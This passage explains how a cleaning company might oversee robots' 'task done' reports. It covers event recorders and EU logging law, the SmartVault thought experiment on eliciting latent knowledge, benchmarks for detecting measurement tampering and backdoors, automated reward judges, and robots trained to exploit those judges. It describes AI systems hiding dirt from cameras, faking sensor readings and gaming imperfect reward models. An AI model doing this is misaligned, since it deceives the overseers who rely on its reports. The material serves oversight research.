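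This establishes which programs the robot started. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it guards against one kind of reward-function tampering, in which the robot replaces the program that computes the reward. It does not protect against input tampering, in which the approved program receives false data. The approved program may also contain a bug that lets the robot alter it while it runs. The company can compare the reward program with a fixed fingerprint because that program should stay the same, but it can't do this for the policy of a robot that keeps learning, because the policy changes all the time.

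### Event recorders and logging law

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it did and, as far as possible, the internal state behind its decisions, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots in 2022.

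Such a recorder could help the cleaning company because it stores more than the reward. If it shows that the brush motor drew no current, a "task done" report is hard to believe. The recorder needs its own connection to the motor, because if it stores only what the robot's main software sends it, a fault in that software can corrupt both the report and the recording. Investigators read the recordings after an accident, but a hidden patch of dirt rarely causes one, so somebody has to read them even when no accident has happened.

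The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, including some robots, to build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime. Makers and users will generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain product-safety laws. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

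The Machinery Regulation, a separate EU law, applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, it requires a record of the decisions made by software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep that record for one year. A log of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines must also collect evidence of interventions in software that matters for safety.

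Both laws are about risk, so they may do little to solve the company's problem. Collision avoidance is a safety function, but deciding whether a carpet is clean normally isn't, so logging "task done" reports would probably be voluntary. Even where the law requires logging, the recorded sensor reading can still be wrong.

### The SmartVault and the limits of asking

Even with all these measures, the company can end up with an intact record of a false reading. The AI system itself may also be a source of evidence, because it may contain information about the tampering that no camera shows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this possibility with a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault.

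A trained model, the predictor, receives the camera images so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos look good to them. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent what happens to the camera.

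Christiano and colleagues recommend installing many independent sensors, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and in their example of an AI system guarding a diamond, the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system itself. They count a human visitor as a sensor too, since in the worst case a powerful system could overpower the visitor and write the report itself. A cleaning robot is unlikely to do that, but it can fool a human reviewer as easily as a camera by covering the dirt with a rug.

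*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, an online response, defends the use of a held-out sensor on the grounds that the system has no incentive to fool it. If faking its reading takes any effort that the system could better use to fake the other sensors, the system won't fake it. This argument covers the system's own tampering but not that of a thief, who may want to fool every sensor. It also fails when fooling the extra sensor takes no extra effort, as when a rug hides dirt from two cameras as easily as from one. Once the company uses the held-out sensor to penalise robots in training, the robots gain by fooling it too, just as the REALab agent gained by evading its tampering detector.

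Christiano and colleagues would prefer to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. They hope it becomes a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has inferred. But it might instead become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. People judge the simple cases correctly, so both kinds of reporter would give the same answers and get the same feedback in training. Their answers would differ only when tampering fools people, and then the human simulator would wrongly answer that the diamond is safe.

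The mirror argument about reward records has the same structure, because two possibilities fit all the data but differ where it matters. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for proposals from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy based on pairs of worlds. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, but the hacked camera shows the same picture in both. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn that reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference.

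Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce an honest system in some cases, and the theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

Friedl and colleagues also explain why streaming all of a robot's data to its supervisors may not help. A drone might send them its camera images and its lidar readings, which measure distances with laser pulses. The supervisors then have the same data as the drone, but they can't interpret a cloud of laser points, so they can't tell the shape of an obstacle even though the drone may estimate it well.

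Some researchers are trying to change what the system learns to imitate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model on answers judged at several levels of oversight quality, with each answer labelled by level, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This still leaves open whether the model has learned what an ideal evaluator would approve or only a more careful version of human judgement.

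### Detecting measurement tampering from the inside

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking instead whether the model's prediction that the diamond will appear on camera came about in the normal way. Normally, the diamond appears because it is in the vault and light reflects off it. If a thief swaps it for a perfect copy between two frames, the video doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies. An overseer would only need to notice that something unusual had produced the picture, not to understand the trick. The plan requires a definition of an explanation, and ARC admitted at the time that it had no adequate one.

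*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the problem testable on language models. Measurement tampering here means manipulating several measurements so that they all show success when the task has failed. One of the paper's four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three measurements then report the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and whether its description mentions a diamond. In a tampered example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

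The detector has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond, and the detector has no labels identifying these cases. Roger and colleagues score the detector by the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

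One of their methods uses failed tampering as training data. When some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, tampering has probably partly failed. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish these inconsistent cases from consistent ones known to be free of tampering, then applies it to cases where all the measurements agree. For the cleaning company, a room that looks clean on the robot's camera but dirty on the ceiling camera would be an inconsistent case.

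This method and three others beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a set of stories about an AI that may fool its auditors, looking for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. A classifier trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the information was in the model and the methods failed to extract it. On a fourth dataset, about whether programs that pass their tests are correct, the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. That dataset contains no traces of failed tampering, and the model predicted the measurements poorly. Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into the data by hand, so no system had learned to tamper in any of these tests.

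Later results are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all their models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but are not yet ready for high-stakes ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.98 for language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its method measures how far the trusted data account for what the model does on a new input. Backdoors are convenient for testing because researchers know where they put them, but a robot that has learned to push a rug over dirt may be harder to detect.

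If a detector did reach 0.98 on cleaning reports, it would greatly help the ten reviewers. Suppose 200 of the day's 20,000 reports are false, and the detector's scores for true and false reports follow bell curves of equal width. It could flag about 180 of the false reports along with 990 true ones. The reviewers could check all 1,170 and still have 830 checks left for reports picked at random. A detector that reached only 0.75 would flag about 49 of the false reports with the same number of false alarms.

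## Automated judges that extend human review

Each day the company's ten reviewers settle 2,000 reports and leave 18,000 open. The company can train a model on the reviewed videos and the reviewers' verdicts to create an automated judge that can score all 20,000 reports. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) estimates the computing cost of one such judge at 19 US cents per 1,000 verdicts, not counting the cost of handling the video. At that rate, computing would cost the company less than four dollars a day.

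The judge copies the reviewers' mistakes along with their skill. Like the reward models described earlier, it can also make errors in rooms unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Learned blockers and trained assistants

An early version of the idea dealt with actions instead of reports. In "Trial without Error" (2017), William Saunders and co-authors had a person watch a learning program play Atari games for about four hours. The person blocked the program whenever it was about to take a catastrophic action, such as shooting its own shields in Space Invaders. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking. The classifier prevented all catastrophes where they were simple to recognise, but only some in Road Runner, because the learning program found situations in which the classifier was wrong. The researchers also calculated that more complex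 environments would need an unrealistic amount of human labour.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and co-authors proposed in 2018, is meant for work that a person can't judge alone. The person first trains assistants on narrower tasks that are easier to check, then uses them to judge the harder task. In their example, a person evaluating a computer chip has one assistant measure its speed, another calculate how much heat it gives off, and a third look for security holes. For the cleaning company, one assistant might list every surface in the video, and another might mark each moment when something blocks the view. The proposal assumes that judging a task is easier than doing it. The paper sets out a research plan but doesn't test the method.

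A related proposal, decomposition, splits a hard question into small ones, such as whether the sink is clean and whether the robot moved the rug. In another, debate, two models argue for opposite answers. A person who could not have found the decisive detail then only has to judge it once a debater points it out. Geoffrey Irving and co-authors tested a small version in 2018, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them. In a debate about a cleaning robot, one model could claim that the room is clean and the other could point to the video frame in which the rug moves.

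*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 methods for judging robot behaviour. Several use decomposition, for example by checking a run event by event, but none stages a debate. The benefit of decomposition is still unclear. Two of the judges tested in the paper, ProcVLM and SOLE-R1, write out the remaining steps or their reasoning before scoring. Both still reported a setback on about a third of the steps where the robot was making progress, which is worse than the typical specialised judge. A judge can also split the task wrongly and then give a smoothly rising score for the wrong procedure.

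### From video and instruction to a score

A robotic reward model receives a video and a written instruction, such as "wipe the table", and returns a score. Most recent ones start from a vision-language model, a large model that has already learned from many images and texts. RoboJev, Chen's judge, works like this:

1. A program picks ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and adds the last frame from any other camera.
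2. An image encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, which go into a language model together with the instruction.
3. The model computes a number $z_1$ for the answer "true" (the robot did the task) and a number $z_0$ for "false".
4. Apart from a small correction to each number, the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)/T}}.$$

Chen chose $T = 0.9$ to make the probabilities match the actual success rates on validation episodes. If "true" leads "false" by 2, the probability of success is 0.90.

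Chen trained the model on 52,598 episodes, and other AI models labeled about a fifth of them. This further reduces the need for human labels, but the new judge also learns any mistakes those models share.

Other reward models return different kinds of numbers. Liang and colleagues sort them into five families by the question that the output answers.

| Family | Question | Possible output for a cleaning robot | Methods |
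|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | The floor is clean with 92% probability | 12 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | The task is 60% complete | 29 |
| Relative | Which is better? | Tuesday's run was better than Monday's | 23 |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, how long will it take, or what reward can it still expect? | 40 seconds to go | 26 |
| Hybrid | Several of these questions | 60% complete, not yet finished, better than Monday's run | 24 |

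Scores for progress, time left and expected reward are easy to confuse. If a robot knocks over its bucket halfway through mopping a room, its progress should fall and the time left should rise. But its expected reward may barely change if the robot usually mops up its spills, so a high expected reward doesn't mean that the floor is clean.

Relative scores have another limit. Many relative models give each run a utility $u$ and fit these utilities to comparisons with the formula

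$$P(A \text{ is better than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the utilities matters, so adding 5 to all of them wouldn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. A model like this can rank two filthy rooms correctly, but the company can't use it to judge whether either is clean enough.

### RoboReward and Robometer

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a judge that grades a whole episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all task requirements met). They chose a graded scale because, in simulation, robots learned faster from a trained judge's progress scores than from its pass-or-fail verdicts.

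Their largest source of data, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million robot demonstrations, and the researchers treated all the ones they used as successes. A judge trained only on these could give everything a 5, so they turned successes into failures or partial successes in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. Second, they cut the video off before the robot finished. They also added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators score robots on real tasks.

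The final training set had 45,072 examples, about as many as the company's reviewers could produce in 23 days. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's grade and the correct one. If a judge gives three episodes a 4, a 2 and a 5 when the correct grades are 5, 2 and 3, its error is $(1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1$. If all five grades were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.665 on 2,831 episodes with grades that people had verified, the lowest of the 22 models tested. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 had an error of 0.811. The RoboReward model's accuracy depended heavily on the robot, and its error reached 1.394 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.

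Training on artificial failures helped much less with real ones. Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller RoboReward model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena episodes, where robots had failed on their own, the error was about the same with artificial failures in training (0.806) as without them (0.797). The rest of the benchmark includes failures made by the same method as the training failures, so part of the overall improvement may come from the model learning patterns specific to that method.

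Robometer is a hybrid model that uses one vision-language model to estimate, at each frame, the robot's progress and the chance that the task is complete, and to judge which of two videos shows the better run. Its training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million runs, including failed and clumsy ones, on 21 kinds of robot. Comparisons are useful for training on failures because a person or program can often tell that a failed run is worse than a successful one without deciding how far the failed run got.

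### A test on 1,117 real-robot videos

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer, the smaller RoboReward model and 25 other judges on the same 1,117 videos. Seven of the judges were general-purpose vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The videos show trained robots attempting 52 tasks, filmed from up to three angles. Human annotators marked each event that advanced the task or set it back, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes its work.

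In a successful run, the robot moves, time passes and the task advances all at once, so a score that merely rises with time looks accurate. The researchers therefore assembled four groups of videos, which they call contrast suites, where these things come apart:

- In the Action–Effect suite, the robot makes the right movements without the right result, for example by wiping with an empty gripper.
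- In the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, it handles the wrong object, puts an object in the wrong place or skips a required step.
- The Persistence/Reversal suite includes runs in which the robot achieves something and then loses it.
- In the Visibility suite, the camera doesn't show enough to judge the result.

A cleaning robot could fail in all these ways if it mopped with a dry mop, cleaned the wrong room, tracked mud over a clean floor or faced the wall.

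The best judges ranked whole runs well. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the run to which a judge gave the highest final score was also the most complete. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete run in 85% of cases and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised judge, did so in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. In a second test, they kept only the tenth of all runs that each judge scored highest. Every run that Robometer selected was fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. The benchmark contains only a few hundred separate runs, so the top tenth is a few dozen at most.

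Some judges also gave high scores to failures. The survey measures false credit as the share of failed runs whose final score is at least the median for completed runs of the same task. On the failed runs in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, false credit was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 72% for a judge called VLAC-8B. There were only 34 such runs, so Robometer's 9% is three runs. If the company had 200 false reports a day and Robometer's rate held, 18 would score at least as high as a typical clean room.

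### Why good final scores can hide missed setbacks

A judge that ranks finished runs well may still miss what goes wrong during them. Liang and colleagues compared each judge with the reference score from one second to the next, for 17,381 steps in which the reference changed. It fell in 1,702 of these. For falls, precision $P$ is the share of reported falls that were real, and recall $R$ is the share of real falls that the judge reported. The F1 score combines them:

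$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Robometer had a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, for an F1 of 0.214, so about four in five of the setbacks it reported were false alarms, and it missed about three in four of the real ones.

The table compares this with two more common measures. The second column gives the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful runs. The third gives Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of runs the judge ranked correctly minus the number it ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs.

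| Judge | Agreement with elapsed time | Ranking of whole runs | F1 for setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward (smaller model) | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the whole video | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

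Researchers often report agreement between a judge's scores and elapsed time as evidence that the judge can track progress, but a judge that tracked only time would score perfectly. RoboReward does well on this measure but very poorly on setbacks, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

Detection also depends on the kind of setback. General-purpose models reported falls in progress much more often after the robot dropped something than at other times. But when they received the whole video, they caught at most 6% of the 54 falls that came after the robot put an object in the wrong place. In one video, the robot drops a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge compares the destination with the instruction. The company might have the same problem if a robot does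 its task well but in the wrong room.

When a robot lost progress it had already made, Robometer did better, detecting 55% of the losses, but all 66 losses came from only seven runs. VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of them, although it was the best specialised single-camera judge at detecting setbacks overall. In one test video, the robot knocks over a shelf it has been putting books on, and VLAC-Cut gives a higher score at the end than before the accident.

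None of the tested judges could answer that the video didn't show enough. For the general-purpose models, this was partly because the researchers instructed them to give an answer every time. Liang and colleagues tried 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of steps when they compared two images at a time. When they received the whole video, their scores barely changed. That is more sensible, but a reviewer still can't tell from the scores that the view is useless.

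A blocked view can also make a success look like a failure. In one video, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the camera on the robot's wrist, which didn't show the opener going in. Someone who saw only the 0.04 couldn't tell whether the robot had failed or the camera had missed it. This problem may be common. Chen had one person label 200 public robot videos, and the result was unclear in 65 of them.

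### Too few recorded failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human evaluators on RoboArena's videos. The first, ReWiND, was trained on successful demonstrations and artificial failures made from them. The second, GVL, used GPT-5 to score the frames of a video. The third, Robo-Dopamine, was a vision-language model with extra training on robot progress. For each pair of runs of the same task with different human scores, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the two runs in the same order as the human. Random guessing would match the human's order half the time.

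The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects over or pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land beside the plate, but the scores from two of the models keep rising. In another, a robot lifts a lid and hits a bowl it was instructed to avoid, and all three models still give it high scores. Success in these tasks depends on how the robot does the job, and a cleaning robot that scrubs a table hard enough to scratch it would present the same problem.

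Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures. Robot failures take time to collect and can damage equipment, and researchers training robots to imitate experts usually filter them out of their datasets. Artificial failures don't fully replace real ones. For instance, a video played backwards doesn't look like a robot dropping a cup.

To test this explanation, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of those failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks but didn't help with tool use. A third version of the prompt also included a score for each moment of a failed run. To get these scores, they had GVL score a pair of runs ten times and kept the scores that ranked the pair as a person had. This version improved agreement by about 10% even on pouring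 and tool use.

This is decent evidence that real failures help, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test. They may help less on a task for which nobody has recorded a failure yet. The company has an advantage in collecting examples, because its reviewers find real failures every day and could save the videos. A written list of things to look for would probably not be enough.

One objection is that the models lack information, such as force and touch, and would still make mistakes if trained on more failures. Tian and colleagues reply that human evaluators manage without those signals. That answer is only partly convincing, since evaluators who run a trial in person can see more than its cameras record. VLAC-Cut's results also suggest that failure data has limits. Its training included failures and recoveries, and it detects setbacks relatively well overall, but it missed most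 cases where a robot lost what it had achieved.

### More cameras and stricter thresholds

Adding cameras is one of the better-supported improvements. In Liang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for setbacks rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received three synchronised views instead of one and compared two moments at a time. It also did better than a majority vote over its answers to the three separate views, so it was combining information from them. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, and they did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a single good view. Their improvement is partly overstated, because Robo-Dopamine expects three images and the single-camera test gave it the same image three times.

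More images don't help every model. Flora-Rewarder did no better with several views tiled into one picture than with one camera. The answers also changed with the choice of main camera, even though the set of views stayed the same.

Another cheap correction is to accept only verdicts that the judge gives with high confidence. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a trained judge to pick out successful runs from simulated videos. The judge estimated the probability that the answer to "did the robot complete the task?" was yes, and a run counted as a success only if

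$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{video, instruction}) > \alpha.$$

Guo and colleagues report that this threshold substantially reduced the number of failures that passed as successes. Raising $\alpha$ also rejects more real successes, but this does little harm when a simulator can easily generate more runs.

Those rejections are a bigger problem for the company, because reviewers have to check every rejected report. Suppose 200 of its 20,000 reports are false. With a low threshold, the judge accepts 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones, so 20 false reports get through and 1,170 reports go to the reviewers. With a high threshold, it accepts 80% of true reports and 2% of false ones. Only four false reports get through, but the reviewers have to check 4,156 reports, about twice as many as they can handle.

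A threshold also relies on the judge's probabilities, which can become less accurate when the robot or setting changes. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. RoboJev's error was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot and 0.148 on robots and laboratories outside its robot-specific training, so a threshold of 0.9 could have a different effect on a new model of cleaning robot. A stricter threshold would not catch a hidden mess if the judge is confident that the room is clean.

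### Which decisions still need a person

An automated judge is most useful when the company only needs to compare runs and can tolerate a few mistakes. It could choose the best of several recorded runs as a training example for other robots, or put the most doubtful reports at the top of the reviewers' queue. Robometer and Flora-Rewarder seem good enough for this, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark, but the company should still test them on its own rooms first.

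Accepting reports without a human check is riskier. RoboJev's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on the familiar type of robot. If its accuracy were the same for both, it would catch about 190 of the company's 200 false reports and wrongly flag 950 true ones. The reviewers could check all of these and still have about 860 checks left. On the unfamiliar robots and laboratories, the balanced accuracy was 78.2%. Under the same assumption, the judge would miss 44 false reports and wrongly flag more than 4,300 true ones. Its extra training on robot videos didn't help in this case, since the original model scored 79.4%. Chen also looked at the test sets during development, so all these scores may be somewhat too high.

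A person should judge the cases where the view is blocked, the robot or task is new, or the quality of the work matters as much as its completion. The random checks also have to continue, even for reports with high scores, because the next judge can't learn to avoid mistakes that nobody found.

Live monitoring needs human backup too, because GPT-6.1 Sol was not accurate enough in either setting to be the only thing that stops a robot before it does damage. When the model compared two images at a time, it caught 36% of setbacks, but two thirds of its alarms were false. When it received the whole video, about a quarter of its alarms were false, but it caught only 24% of setbacks.

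Providing the training reward is the most demanding use of an automated judge, because the robot learns to do whatever earns a high score, including things the judge wrongly rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on RoboReward's scores, and it opened a drawer in 80% of trials, up from 10% before training and close to the 90% it reached with human scores. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it reached 50% with RoboReward and 75% with human scores. People scored the final trials, so the researchers could see the difference between the two training methods.

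## What happens when a robot is trained against an automated judge

A judge that is accurate on existing videos may still be unsafe to train on, because training changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot ends up facing the wall in 2 of 100 recorded episodes. The judge wrongly scores those two as successes and gets the other 98 right, so its accuracy is 98%. If the judge's score then becomes the training reward, facing the wall earns the top score every time, and the robot may come to do it in every episode. The same judge's accuracy would then be 0%.

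*Robometer* (2026), which introduced the judge of that name, reports that another judge, RoboReward, often gave 5 out of 5 in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on those scores often dropped corn into a dish rack instead of the pot. The Robometer judge also had a similar weakness.

### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues instructed a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed episode counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. A program read these distances from the simulator, so the results did not depend on any judge.

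The starting policy was trained to imitate demonstrations. Each training run lasted 5,040 episodes, and the reward after each episode was the probability of success that Robometer computed from eight frames. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows how the results changed on 512 test episodes.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
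| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point difference in the last row is within the margin of error. Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and in three more runs on a second machine. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

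Robometer training also raised wrong-drawer failures on a physical arm, from 8.3% to 24.2%, and success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies trained on the true drawer opening succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. There were 120 trials for each training reward. The difference of 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

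### Why the judge looked accurate

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a judge separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

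On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But 352 of the 424 failures were episodes in which the arm opened neither drawer far enough, and Robometer easily recognised those. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, its AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

$$\tfrac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \tfrac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

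Luo and colleagues also rescored the videos under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, episodes where the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

### The reweighting rule

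A standard result explains why success and wrong-drawer failures rose together. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of episode $\tau$ under the starting policy and $r(\tau)$ the judge's score. KL-regularised optimisation chooses new probabilities $p(\tau)$ that maximise

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau p(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy stays the same and grows as it moves away from its start. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ is zero, where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

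$$r(\tau) - \beta\left(\log \frac{p(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $p(\tau)$ gives

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all episodes. Training thus multiplies each episode's frequency by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The same applies to a whole outcome, such as "wrong object", if all its episodes have the same score. Otherwise the multiplier is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those episodes.

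Here is an illustrative case with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Wrong-object failures nearly double even though they score lower than successes, because both outcomes replace other failures that score only 0.20. With light training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average for all episodes, which is 0.38 here.

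Under heavy training, the outcome that the judge scores highest becomes the most common. With $\beta = 0.02$, successes would reach 94% and wrong-object failures would fall to 6%. If the two scores were swapped, so that wrong-object failures scored 0.80 and successes 0.75, the success rate would still rise at $\beta = 0.5$, to 31%, but at $\beta = 0.02$ it would drop to 9% and wrong-object failures would make up the other 91%. An early rise in success is therefore not evidence that more training will help.

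Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random noise patterns that steered the policy. In one run, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The rule is only approximate for full training, because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Applied to the drawer task's 512 starting episodes, the rule predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, the measured changes were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

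### Predictions made before training

The rule was also tested on a second simulated task, because predicting a new result is harder than fitting a known one. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy was an alternative to stacking the red cube, and the result depended on which scored higher.

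When the decoy was almost the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower position, whichever cube that was. The researchers fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the lower position | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Red cube in the lower position, near-red decoy in the upper | No increase | 18% → 0% |
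| Decoy in the lower position, near-red in some episodes and blue in others | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the arrangement where decoy stacks had increased, training on the true reward instead eliminated them. Adding a blue decoy helped because Robometer could tell blue from red. The policy chose one position for both decoy colours, and the scores averaged over both colours favoured the red cube's position.

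Training with the judge ruined the policy when the two cubes were in one arrangement but worked well when they were swapped. A developer who tested only the arrangement with the red cube in the lower position would have approved the judge.

### Exploited judges and judges too weak to teach

Training can also fail because the judge gives too little guidance. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from exploitation of the judge by comparing perceived with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score the judge gives in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is calculated the same way from the ground-truth reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has exploited the judge. If both are low, the judge correctly gives failed attempts low scores, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

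A judge that gives a 0 to every room that isn't spotless would be hard to exploit. But a cleaning robot that has never produced a spotless room would get a 0 for everything it tried, so training would not favor scrubbing over standing still.

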